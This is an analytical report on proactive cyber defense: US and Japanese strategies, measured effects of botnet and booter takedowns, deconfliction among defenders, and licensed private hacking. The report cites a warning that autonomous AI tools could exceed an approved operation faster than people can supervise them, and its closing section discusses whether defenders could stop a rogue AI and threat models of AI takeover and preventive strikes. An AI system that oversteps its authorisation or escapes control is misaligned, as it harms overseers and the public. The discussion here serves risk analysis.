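The administration published that strategy on 6 March, in the first days of the war with Iran. RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* (2026) describes a document with five pages of content and raises considerable questions about how its ambitions would work in practice. The first of the strategy's six pillars includes using offensive and defensive cyber operations to disrupt hostile networks (Smith, *Trump Cyber Strategy Outlines Offensive Posture, Federal Network Security Push*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that disruption was already a pillar of President Biden's 2023 strategy and that the main change is a more confrontational tone.

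Civilian agencies have moved the same way. On 9 September the FBI published its first cyber strategy, and Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Publishes First-Ever Cyber Strategy, With Focus on Disrupting Threat Actors* quotes a security specialist who welcomed its emphasis on disruption over prosecution. In October CISA promised to replace "passive defense" with an anticipatory approach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). Trump had also authorised vetted private companies in August to join operations against foreign criminals. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth Issues Memo to Counter Foreign Threats to Elections* reports that on 22 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Cyber Command to prioritise keeping foreign actors out of US elections. Cyber Command had targeted the troll farm eight years earlier as part of the same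 task.

The Pentagon's own cyber strategy is overdue. Sutton told a House panel that she expected to finish it in the summer, according to The Record's *New Defense Department cyber strategy imminent, official says*. On 2 September, Defense One's sources expected its release early the following week, with an emphasis on AI and on planning cyber operations alongside air strikes. No report of its release seems to have followed, and Otto's account of Sutton's speech on 22 September does not mention a published strategy. It may still exist in classified form. In 2023 the Pentagon sent Congress a classified strategy in May and released a public summary in September.

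Tulsa Today's *National Cyber Director Selected* (2026) reported that in November Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to run the White House cyber office.

### Japan's law

Japan later adopted active defense, partly because of American pressure. In 2020 the US National Security Agency found that Chinese military hackers had entered Japan's most sensitive defense networks without Japanese experts noticing. *Japan goes on the offensive against cyberattacks* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, recounts that the agency's head flew to Tokyo to urge action, and that a former American intelligence chief told Japanese lawmakers in 2022 that Japan's cybersecurity was the worst among US allies.

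Japan's parliament passed its active cyber defense law in May 2025. Since 1 October 2026 the police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, have been able to enter a hostile server and neutralise it before it does damage, according to The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*. The process usually begins with intelligence about an attack, or with a warning from a business such as a power company. The government then decides whether to act, in the National Security Council if necessary. An independent commission under Hiroko Kondo, a former senior judge, gives final permission. If there is no time to ask, the law allows officers to act first and notify the commission afterwards.

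Japan's arrangement is much tighter than the American one. The Pentagon generally has to tell congressional committees about a sensitive military cyber operation within 48 hours, but it does not need an outside body's consent. Asking first takes time, and attackers may move on while officers wait. If attackers abandon a server at random after ten days of use on average, officers who wait two days for approval will find it still in use 82 percent of the time, and those who wait a week will find it in use only half the time. The urgency exception will therefore matter a great deal. If officials used it routinely, the commission would mostly review operations that had already finished.

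Japan's government had to reinterpret the constitution's renunciation of war to allow the armed forces to take part, according to TechRadar's *Japan joins list of countries turning towards offensive cyber operations*. The Japanese broadcaster TV Asahi reported that one senior figure privately described the new power as going on the attack first, and another compared it with the ability to strike enemy bases. Such remarks make it harder for the government to defend the operations abroad as ordinary police work, as it would need to do if a country complained that Japan had disabled a server there.

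The other half of the system, the government's powers to collect and act on communications data, takes effect later, on 23 November 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). The law limits analysis to technical data such as internet addresses, which computers sort automatically, and excludes traffic that begins and ends inside Japan.

Critics object that the constitution guarantees the secrecy of communications. Japan Today's *Japan to enforce cyber measures to neutralize hostile servers* acknowledges that the system would partly restrict that right and raises the question of what will stop the government from overusing it. The limits on content offer real protection, but records of which addresses contact each other can still reveal a lot about a person, including whether he is in touch with a lawyer or a foreign journalist. Kondo's commission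 also oversees this monitoring, so both Japanese citizens and the owners of foreign servers depend on its independence for protection.

Until late 2027, Japan will be able to enter hostile servers but will lack its own large-scale means of finding them. It will depend on its own companies and on allied agencies, such as the one that found the 2020 intrusion. Operators of critical infrastructure have had to report breaches since October. Recorded Future thinks the main difficulty will be connecting such clues fast enough to recognise a wider campaign.

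On 28 October, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Regierung kündigt harte Maßnahmen gegen Cyberangriffe an* that the government wanted to disable the computers behind a growing number of cyberattacks, but still described this as a plan. It is unclear whether police or soldiers have entered a server yet, and the government might keep the first operation secret to avoid warning other attackers.

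## Taking down criminal servers and botnets: effects measured before and after

Cyber Command keeps most of its results secret, but outsiders can often measure what happens when police take over criminals' servers. Attacks leave traces on machines that researchers control, and many criminals advertise openly to customers. Researchers therefore have better evidence on takedowns than on most other ways of acting first.

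### How a takedown works

A botnet is a network of infected computers that receive commands from control servers. Investigators run the malware on a test machine to see which servers it contacts, then get a court order or help from the companies hosting those servers. They try to seize all the servers at once, because any server left running can send the infected machines a new list of addresses. They may also redirect the infected machines to a harmless server, called a sinkhole, which records which machines connect and sends no commands.

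A sinkhole cuts criminals off from infected machines but leaves the malware in place. Millions of machines still had the Conficker worm years after defenders sinkholed it. Courts therefore sometimes let police delete malware from other people's computers. In December 2023 the FBI removed malware from hundreds of American routers that Volt Typhoon had used to disguise its traffic. Restarting a router undid the FBI's protection against reinfection, so owners still had to replace or secure old equipment.

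Seizing a criminal website is simpler. The company that registered its domain name redirects visitors to a police page. The operator may still have the site's servers and can buy another name for a few dollars.

### Police action against attack-for-hire sites

Attack-for-hire sites, often called booters, charge perhaps $10 to $20 a month to knock a website or a rival gamer offline. Many use reflection, in which the attacker sends small requests to ordinary servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers run honeypots that pose as such servers, so they can count the attacks and see the victims' addresses.

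*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) analyzed these counts from June 2016 to April 2019 with an interrupted time series, which uses the trend and the usual seasonal pattern to predict what would have happened without an intervention, then compares that prediction with the actual counts. Because attacks were growing by about 1 percent a week, if an operation cut them by 32 percent for ten weeks, comparing the ten weeks before and after would show a fall of only about a quarter.

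Attacks fell well below the model's prediction in five periods, each of which matched a publicised event. The last column gives the drop multiplied by its length, an estimate of how many weeks' worth of attacks the event may have prevented.

| Event | Drop | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
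| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

By this measure, closing the market on HackForums, a large hacking forum, prevented the most attacks, although police seized nothing. The forum's owner shut the market after a phone call with an FBI agent, and buyers then had no obvious place to compare sites. Sentencing had less consistent effects, and Collier and colleagues warn that other events may have contributed to the large drop in attacks after the Mirai case.

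The researchers looked for drops first and then for events that might explain them, which makes coincidental matches more likely. Their timeline includes twelve dated events in about 150 weeks, so a drop starting at random would have had roughly a one in six chance of falling within two weeks after one of them. Five matches are much harder to attribute to luck than one. Differences between countries also help link the changes to the events. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell in the United States and Germany but more than doubled in the Netherlands, probably in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

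In *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues studied the December 2018 seizure using traffic from two internet providers and a major exchange point. Traffic to the servers that booters abuse fell sharply, in one case to 23 percent of its earlier level. But they found no significant fall in the attack traffic reaching victims or in the number of victims. Collier and colleagues suggest that this analysis missed seasonal effects because it covered only a few months. Kopp and colleagues also counted a victim only if it received more than a gigabit per second from more than ten servers, so they could have missed a fall in smaller attacks.

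### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022 police seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. They seized 13 more domains on 5 May 2023. For *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) worked with the police and hosted the page that replaced the seized sites, so they could record every visit.

After the December seizures, 25 of the 48 booters came back, half of them within 19 hours. After the May seizures, all 11 came back, in a median of 42 hours. Nine of those had also lost domains in December, and their operators typically had a site running within an hour of registering a new domain.

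Attacks fell after December in four datasets. The table gives the approximate change in weekly counts and the smaller drop that remains after accounting for trend and season, calculated here from the model's coefficients.

| Source of the count | Attacks per week, before and after | Simple drop | Drop in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge University's honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
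| AmpPot, another honeypot network | 80,000 to 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| NETSCOUT, a security company (attacks of the type booters favour) | 100,000 to 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| Booters' own published counters | 55 million to 45 million | 18% | 13% |

The other main type of attack in NETSCOUT's data fell from 300,000 to 240,000 a week, but according to the model, the seizures caused almost none of that decline. The drops lasted at most about six weeks, and the May seizures had no significant effect in any of the data sets.

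Even six weeks may overstate the effect of the seizures. Some of the data also show a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable operation. The data cover only two Christmases, so the model can hardly estimate the normal seasonal change. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the December 2022 drop as an upper limit on the seizures' effect.

### Botnets that came back

Two operations targeted TrickBot, a botnet that gave ransomware gangs access to companies, in the autumn of 2020. Cyber Command reportedly sent the infected machines false settings that cut them off from their control servers. Microsoft got an American court order against the servers and said that by 18 October it and its partners had disabled 120 of the 128 they had identified.

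The botnet could still recover. Suppose each infected machine carries a list of 20 servers chosen at random. If 94 percent of all servers are gone, the machine still has a 71 percent chance of reaching at least one. A year later, TrickBot's operators were helping to rebuild another botnet, Emotet, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*.

Emotet spread through malicious emails and sold access to the computers it infected. In January 2021 police from eight countries took control of at least 700 of its servers (Paganini, 2021, *Operation Reacharound*). That April they used the network to make the malware uninstall itself. Emotet returned in mid-November, about ten months after the police took control of the servers.

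How much Emotet had lost when it returned after the takedown depends on the measure. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) counted about 130,000 infected machines in the first four months after the return. Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million before the takedown, although over a much longer period. Check Point Research's *Malware Spotlight* estimated that the returning botnet's activity was at least half its January 2021 level. A botnet's activity can apparently recover long before its size does.

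The ten-month silence also isn't all due to the police. Emotet went quiet without a takedown from February to July 2020, according to Sophos' *Emotet malware the report of my death was an exaggeration*, and again between July and November 2022, according to ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus*. A simple before-and-after comparison could credit the police with a break that the operators would have taken anyway.

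Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers at the security company AdvIntel, who thought that some of Emotet's customers, the operators of the Conti ransomware, had a large part in its return. As long as gangs will pay for access to infected computers, someone has a reason to rebuild the botnets that provide it.

In May 2025, Microsoft and its partners seized or blocked about 2,300 domains used by Lumma, a program that steals passwords. Microsoft had found 394,000 Windows computers infected with Lumma in the previous two months. By July, security researchers saw Lumma targeting nearly as many accounts as before the operation.

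### LockBit and the rivals who gained

LockBit rented ransomware to criminals called affiliates and took 20 percent of the ransoms. It accounted for a quarter of the victims that ransomware gangs listed on their websites in 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *The LockBit takedown one year on* (2025). In February 2024, British-led investigators who had secretly got into its systems took over the website where it published stolen data. They used the site to release their findings about the group, and affiliates who logged in found a personal message from the police.

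In May 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency reported in *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* that monthly LockBit attacks in the UK had fallen by 73 percent since its operation against the group, and active affiliates from 194 to 69. The agency was measuring its own operation, over less than three months. It also named the group's leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, who faced sanctions and an American indictment but remained free.

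Counts based on criminals' websites were much more erratic. NCC Group's *LockBit 3.0 ends eight-month reign as most prominent threat actor* (2024) recorded 23 LockBit attacks in April, 60 percent fewer than in March. The company counted 176 in May, when the police named Khoroshev (Williams, 2024, *NCC Group reports 665% surge in LockBit ransomware attacks*), and 11 in June (NCC Group, 2024). The National Crime Agency had already found that LockBit was padding its new site with old victims and other gangs' attacks, so the group may have inflated the May count to look healthy.

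LockBit eventually recovered. It announced a new version in September 2025, opened another new site that December, and soon listed more than 100 alleged victims there, according to Arete's *LockBit 5.0*. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) ranks it fourth, with 163 of the 2,122 victims that all gangs listed in the first three months of 2026. That is about 8 percent, a third of its share in 2023, though different companies compiled the figures for the two years.

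Even a lasting drop in one gang's attacks may do little for victims if its affiliates move to other gangs. In April 2024, when LockBit's attacks had fallen to 23, NCC Group counted 356 ransomware attacks worldwide, compared with 352 a year earlier. LockBit had probably gained affiliates from a rival in the same way. Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Fallout* found that 20 affiliates joined LockBit in December 2023, when police disrupted its rival ALPHV, compared with about ten a month over the previous year and a half.

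Suppose one gang carries out 25 of 100 attacks, and a takedown cuts its attacks to 5. If its affiliates carry out 16 of the 20 lost attacks with rival gangs instead, total attacks fall only from 100 to 96. The police can truthfully report an 80 percent drop in the gang's attacks. A researcher who uses the rivals as a comparison group will make the effect look even larger, because the rivals' attacks rose from 75 to 91. Counting all attacks avoids this error, but a 4 percent fall is hard to distinguish from ordinary monthly variation.

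Booter customers also moved to other sites after takedowns. The December 2018 seizures closed two of the three largest sites, and the third ended up with about 60 percent of the market. After the December 2022 seizures, the lost customers went to new small sites rather than to the biggest ones.

### Seized servers and lost trust

Operators can replace a domain in hours, but customers are slower to return. The booters that came back under new names after the December 2022 seizure had 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than before. Another 23 never returned, including one whose operator called the income "risky and unsustainable" the day after the seizure. The total number of attacks still recovered, which suggests that many buyers found other sites or methods.

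Police have tried to damage trust in booters directly. Before the December 2022 seizures, British investigators set up fake booters that let people register and then warned them that buying attacks was illegal. These drew about 7,000 visits in two months but were mostly inactive after a week or so. Forum users warned each other about the traps. Five years earlier, forum discussions had mostly dismissed the British police as incapable, but by 2023 users were more worried about arrest.

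The police had better material on LockBit. They showed that the group had kept stolen data after victims paid, and that up to 114 of its 194 affiliates had paid to join without ever earning a ransom. Rumours spread among criminals that its leader was an informer. Two major forums had already banned him for his behaviour, so he had fewer places to reassure people. We can't separate the damage the police did from the damage he had already done.

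Exposing a criminal group's members can hurt it without a police seizure. Several months after Lumma recovered, someone published the supposed personal details of its operators, and customers began moving to competing programs. Lumma was spreading again by early 2026, so this effect faded as well.

The effect of arrests is harder to isolate because police usually make them alongside seizures. An operator in jail can't reopen his site the next day. But many operators live in countries that won't extradite them, and when one is arrested, his customers can go elsewhere.

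If each round of seizures suppresses booter attacks for six weeks, police would need eight or nine rounds a year to sustain that effect, and the May 2023 results suggest that each further round has less effect. A cheaper approach targets the buyers. From December 2017 to June 2018, British investigators bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that such attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British addresses stopped growing, while attacks on American addresses grew faster than before. Nobody in the United States saw the adverts, so it served as a comparison group, which most studies of takedowns lack. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues, and attacks began to rise again within months of its end.

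## Keeping many defenders out of each other's way

Takedowns usually need several police forces and companies to work together, but other defenders may be pursuing the same target without their knowledge. Independent defenders can repeat each other's work, destroy a source that someone else was watching, alert the target, or attack one another. Deconfliction refers to arrangements for preventing these problems.

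### How defenders have collided

In June 2013 Microsoft, working with the FBI, used a court order to seize domains behind more than 1,400 botnets built with Citadel, a program that steals bank passwords. Roman Hüssy, the Swiss researcher who started the volunteer project abuse.ch, calculated that security researchers had already pointed about a quarter of some 4,000 seized domains to their own sinkholes. More than 300 of those domains pointed to Hüssy's sinkhole, which had been identifying infected machines so that a non-profit could warn the networks' owners. The seizure stopped the warnings that relied on those domains.

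A year later Microsoft took over domains belonging to No-IP, a service that gives a computer a fixed name even if its internet address changes. Microsoft wanted to block about 18,000 names that criminals were using and let all other traffic through. Its servers couldn't handle the load, and No-IP said 1.8 million customers lost service. The security company Kaspersky reported that the seizure affected at least a quarter of the sophisticated hacking groups it was tracking, and expected them to be more careful about using such services. Microsoft returned the domains within days. No-IP said it would have removed the criminals' names if Microsoft had asked.

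In Detroit in November 2017, undercover officers from one precinct posed as drug dealers to arrest buyers. Officers from another precinct took them for real dealers and ordered them to the ground. More police arrived, and local television reported that the two teams drew guns and threw punches.

In the fourth case, the agencies knew about each other but disagreed. By early 2008, American commanders believed extremists were using a web forum to plan attacks on troops in Iraq. The Washington Post reported in 2010 that the CIA and the Saudi government had set up the forum to watch extremists. Military specialists shut it down over the CIA's objections and accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas.

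Reports like these can show how a collision happened, but not how common collisions are. We know about Citadel because a volunteer complained publicly, which intelligence agencies rarely do. If two teams learn of each other in time and one withdraws, there is usually nothing to report.

### Who gets to decide

The dispute over the forum illustrates a more general problem. Suppose five agencies each judge whether an operation would do more harm than good, and each has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. If the operation would do more harm than good and any agency may act alone, there is about a 23 percent chance that at least one will wrongly go ahead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

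| Rule among the five agencies | Chance that a harmful operation goes ahead | Chance that a useful operation doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 23% | almost none |
| Any one may veto | almost none | 23% |
| The majority decides | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Voting looks like by far the best option, but only because the example gives every agency the same information. In 2008 the CIA knew what the forum was revealing, and agencies that didn't know this could have outvoted the CIA.

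American rules for military hacking moved away from the veto in 2018, when Trump let the defense secretary approve more operations alone.

### Registers and task forces

When defenders get in each other's way because they don't know about each other, as in Detroit, a register can solve the problem. Suppose ten undercover teams each choose one of a city's 200 drug corners at random every night. On a given night, each team has only a 4 percent chance of meeting another, so its members may see little reason to check the register. But the chance that at least two teams will meet somewhere in the city is 20 percent.

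American police use three linked registers. An officer enters the time, place and radius of a planned operation and a contact number, and the software compares the entry with everyone else's. If two operations overlap, both teams get an alert and can phone each other without putting their case files into a shared system. Teams can register suspects in a similar way. But if officers register only 80 percent of operations, the chance that two overlapping operations are both in the system is only 64 percent.

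Intelligence agencies are reluctant to put their targets in a shared list, which would be very valuable to a spy. They could instead compare scrambled versions of their lists to reveal only the matches, but simple scrambling doesn't protect ordinary internet addresses. There are only about four billion of them, so a computer can scramble them all and check the results against a scrambled list. The agencies would need either a more elaborate cryptographic method or a third party they all trusted.

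In a joint task force, each agency sends people who can search its own files and speak for it. The FBI leads one for cyber investigations with more than 30 member agencies. Under the "best athlete" model in the strategy the FBI published in September 2026, the partner with the best authority, access or capability leads each phase of an operation, according to a law firm's summary on the legal news site Mondaq. Members could still disagree about whether to shut down a useful source of intelligence.

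### Conficker and the missing registry

Computers infected with the Conficker worm, which appeared in late 2008, generated a new list of 250 internet domains every day and contacted them for instructions. Researchers worked out the formula and began registering the domains before the worm's author could. In February 2009 Microsoft, security companies and the organizations that run the domain name system formed the Conficker Working Group to coordinate this work.

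The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 domains a day, spread over more than a hundred national and other registries, and each infected computer tried 500 of them. If one registry in a hundred had not cooperated, about 500 domains a day would have remained available. By registering them all, the author could have reached more than 99 percent of the machines that day (1 − 0.99^500). The group therefore needed nearly every registry to cooperate.

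A later review funded by the US Department of Homeland Security credited the group with keeping the botnet's author from controlling most of it, but described the failure to clean the infected computers as the group's main shortcoming. The group's success was also incomplete because the new version let infected machines pass updates directly to each other, a feature the botnet's author used in April 2009.

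### What companies share, and what they keep

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre. When a member bank finds a server that sends fraudulent emails, for example, the centre can remove the bank's name from the report and send the server's address to the other members. Colour labels show how widely recipients may share the information. Some groups add a second label that limits what recipients may do with it. Under the strictest version, they may do only things the attacker can't notice, such as searching their own stored logs.

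Sharing could be very useful because each company sees so little. In 2020, Dutch researchers compared two expensive commercial services that claimed to track the same 22 hacking groups. The services' indicators, such as the addresses and files the groups used, overlapped by only 2.5 to 4 percent on average. But the small overlap could also mean many of the indicators were poor.

The record of the federal government's automated sharing system is less encouraging. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through it had fallen by 93 percent in two years, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing. An earlier audit found that many indicators lacked the context recipients needed to act on them.

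Companies also have reasons not to report breaches. Suppose a report costs a firm 3 units in legal review and risk, and saves each of 50 others 1 unit. The total saving is 50 units, but the firm gets none of it unless others reciprocate. A report may also reveal the company's weaknesses to rivals, customers and regulators. To ease this last fear, the FBI promised in its September strategy to "pursue the actor, not the victim" and to collect only evidence of the crime. It also plans automated sharing with operators of critical infrastructure, so that warnings reach them sooner. Fixler and Ummettala (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, discuss a new set of federal councils meant to restore formal coordination with industry. They think trust matters more than the framework the government uses.

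The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits, including under competition law, when they share signs of an attack with the government or each other. It also exempts the shared information from disclosure rules. The Act has lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). It is now due to expire on 11 December 2026.

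A long extension has support in both parties. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House included one, through 2035, in its annual defense bill, and that 35 business associations have urged Congress to keep it. But the Senate had not begun debating its own defense bill after a procedural vote failed in July. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, will accept a long renewal only with a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The Act and government funding expire on the same day, and another temporary funding law looked inevitable, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. Congress has used such laws to extend the Act before.

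Nobody seems to have published a count of what companies shared before and during the lapses, which might have shown how much the Act matters. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, hasn't seen "too much change". He thinks the uncertainty may have put off organisations that had not yet started sharing. His members already have sharing agreements and are used to sharing, so their behaviour is weak evidence about newcomers. In November the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that experts see uncertainty over liability as a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools.

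### Licensed private hackers

On 12 August 2026 President Trump went beyond information sharing and ordered a programme under which vetted American companies may break into the systems of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf, either to spy on them unnoticed or to disrupt and destroy them. The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) does not allow victims to hack back on their own authority.

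The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security each appoint a director, and the two must coordinate before either approves an operation. The memorandum left the detailed procedures to them, with a deadline of 11 October, but it requires roughly the following:

1. A vetted company collects information about a criminal group from its clients or from government agencies.
2. It proposes an operation against a named target, using a standard form.
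3. Officials check whether the operation would interfere with the work of other federal agencies.
4. They check that the target is a foreign criminal group and not an arm of a state, and the Justice Department decides whether a court must approve.
5. A director gives written approval and instructions.
6. The company acts under supervision. If it finds that it has hit an American person or computer by mistake, it must stop and report this.

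The directors can't approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would count as a use of force under international law. It is unclear whether anyone else can approve one. The departments may also require a company to deposit at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract.

The case for the programme is that the government lacks people and time, as Cyber Command's leaders admit. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* points out that some companies have intelligence capabilities close to a state's, and that they could act quickly and at scale against ransomware gangs and the scam compounds of East Asia. Small specialist firms could also take part, which might weaken the hold of the large defense contractors.

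The checks may take away much of the speed advantage. CSIS warns that telling criminals apart from state hackers can take months of intelligence work. If gangs abandon servers as quickly as in the Japanese example, a company that waits 30 days for approval has a 5 percent chance of finding its target still in use.

The programme may not be operating yet. On 15 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still preparing it and had not decided how to pay or protect the companies.

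### Hitting the wrong target

Defenders have often been wrong about who was behind an intrusion. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into Pentagon computers through a network in the Gulf. Some officials suspected Iraq, but the culprits were two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli. In 2018, malware that disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea contained false clues pointing to North Korea. The American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence.

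Even when defenders correctly identify the attackers, the attack may be coming through another victim's machine, as when Volt Typhoon used home routers, and disabling that machine would harm its owner.

To speed up approval, the memorandum tells officials to assume that a group is independent of any government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This makes them more likely to approve groups that secretly work for a state. Suppose companies propose 100 groups, 20 of which secretly work for a state, and officials have clear intelligence on only five of those 20. They would approve 95 groups, of which 15, or 16 percent, work for a state. Requiring proof of independence would exclude most of these 15, but also many real criminals about whom little is known.

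The definition of a state group is also narrow. The text excludes only groups that are part of a government or operate wholly under its direction, although CSIS describes state-associated groups as off limits. A Russian gang that takes occasional orders from an intelligence service would still be a permitted target. In *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (2026), Cooper and Chertoff, two lawyers at Jenner & Block, suggest that reaching such proxies may be part of the purpose. The law firm Steptoe raises a related problem with scam centres in Southeast Asia. The United States has accused politicians there of profiting from the gangs and protecting them, and a government may treat an attack on criminals it protects as an attack on itself.

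### Retaliation and liability

Steptoe also expects that escalation would probably harm companies that never joined the programme, since foreign hackers can choose any American target. Companies that do join worry about violence against their staff, particularly from drug cartels, which the administration counts among transnational criminal organisations. CSIS recommends planning in advance to protect employees. An opinion article in Fair Observer warns of a wider arms race and notes that China revised its law on mobilising civilians for defense 16 days after the memorandum. The timing is weak evidence of retaliation, because governments rarely draft such a revision in two weeks.

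American law normally makes it a crime to enter a computer without permission. The programme relies on an exemption for lawful investigations by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but Cooper and Chertoff note that no court has squarely decided whether the exemption covers a company working for those agencies. The memorandum also did not settle what happens if the company is sued, if its insurer refuses to pay, or if it breaks the law of the country where the server is. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, warns that autonomous AI tools could exceed an approved operation faster than people can supervise them. Cooper and Chertoff add that such actions would fall outside the government supervision on which the legal protection depends.

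### Who is missing from the clearance

The memorandum requires deconfliction among federal law enforcement, the intelligence agencies, and the State, Treasury, Defense and Justice departments. The programme's office would see all the companies' proposals, so it could also stop two companies from targeting each other. But the list leaves out allied governments and independent researchers, and the agencies would not have known about Hüssy's sinkholes unless he had told them. The State Department could consult allies, and officials could ask researchers informally, but an operation can go ahead without either step.

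The strategy that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published on 26 October covers more of these people. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agency promised to integrate the defenses of government, industry, local authorities and international organisations, and to explain within 180 days how it will do so. The White House also plans to put its own cyber teams under two security councils but gave no completion date, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. If these plans go ahead separately, a researcher who wants to protect a sinkhole may have to register it with several offices, any of which could overlook it.

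## Whether many defenders with AI could hunt down one rogue

Thousands of organisations might hunt a rogue AI at once, and they could get in each other's way far more often than police forces and companies do now. Optimists think the defenders' numbers would outweigh the confusion. Their argument has five steps:

1. Most people, companies and governments want to be safe, and they own most of the world's computers.
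2. Most capable AI systems will therefore work for them and will outnumber any rogue, human or AI.
3. AI agents, in which a language model plans and carries out a task over many steps, can read logs and inspect machines much faster than people can.
4. A rogue needs computers, money or materials to do grave harm, so it will leave traces.
5. The defenders will find those traces and stop it in time.

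The AI researcher Yann LeCun has long defended a version of this view, in which good AI systems keep bad ones in check. Societies already control most burglars this way. If police have a 10 percent chance of catching a burglar after each break-in, they have an 88 percent chance of catching him by his twentieth. The argument is much weaker if the rogue needs to succeed only once.

### When one success is enough

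Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality the plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb is hard to make, but he thinks this is luck. He hypothesises that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at policing and global cooperation. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

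The danger comes partly from what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. If one person in ten million belongs to this group, there are about 800 of them worldwide, and police who stopped 99 percent would still miss about eight.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He thinks a general defense against such weapons would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. He also suggests cheaper partial measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he doubts that technology is moving in this direction and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Surveillance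 on Bostrom's scale would give defenders the access they need, so people who reject it have to accept a less complete search.

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He argues that powerful, well-behaved AGIs would often fail to stop an out-of-control one, because attack may be easier than defense, people may not trust the well-behaved AGIs enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources. He doubts that better cybersecurity or global coordination would solve this. The measures he thinks might work are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, and he considers them unlikely.

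The answer depends mainly on how much less effort attack takes than defense. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and a rogue searching at random has a 26 percent chance of finding any particular one. Defenders have already searched ten times as much and fixed what they found. They will have fixed about 95 flaws, yet the rogue still has a 73 percent chance of finding at least one of the others. If the defenders search twenty times as much, its chance falls to 6 percent. Many defenders can therefore beat a rogue even when attack takes less effort, but they have to repeat this work for every program that could do serious harm, while the rogue can concentrate on one.

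Defenders also need permission. A security company can search its clients' computers and police can act in their own country, but a rogue can use any machine it breaks into. Defenders do have money, public trust and the help of other governments, but the owner of a power station may still hesitate to let an AI system shut the station down, because the system could do great damage if it made a mistake or an attacker took control of it.

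People who expect defense to fail may want to strike first. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd predicts that whoever first controls AGI will probably take some drastic step to stop dangerous systems from spreading, even if it is risky. That step would be a preventive strike, as uncertain as sabotaging a rival's AI project.

Defenders could instead protect whatever a rogue might attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a RAND paper that was hopeful about safeguards against an AI far more capable than people. Some of those safeguards have already failed against human attackers. For example, keeping computers off the internet did not protect Natanz from Stuxnet. But the commentary also argues that this approach has a great advantage, because safeguards around weapons, water and power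 would work against any rogue, whoever built it.

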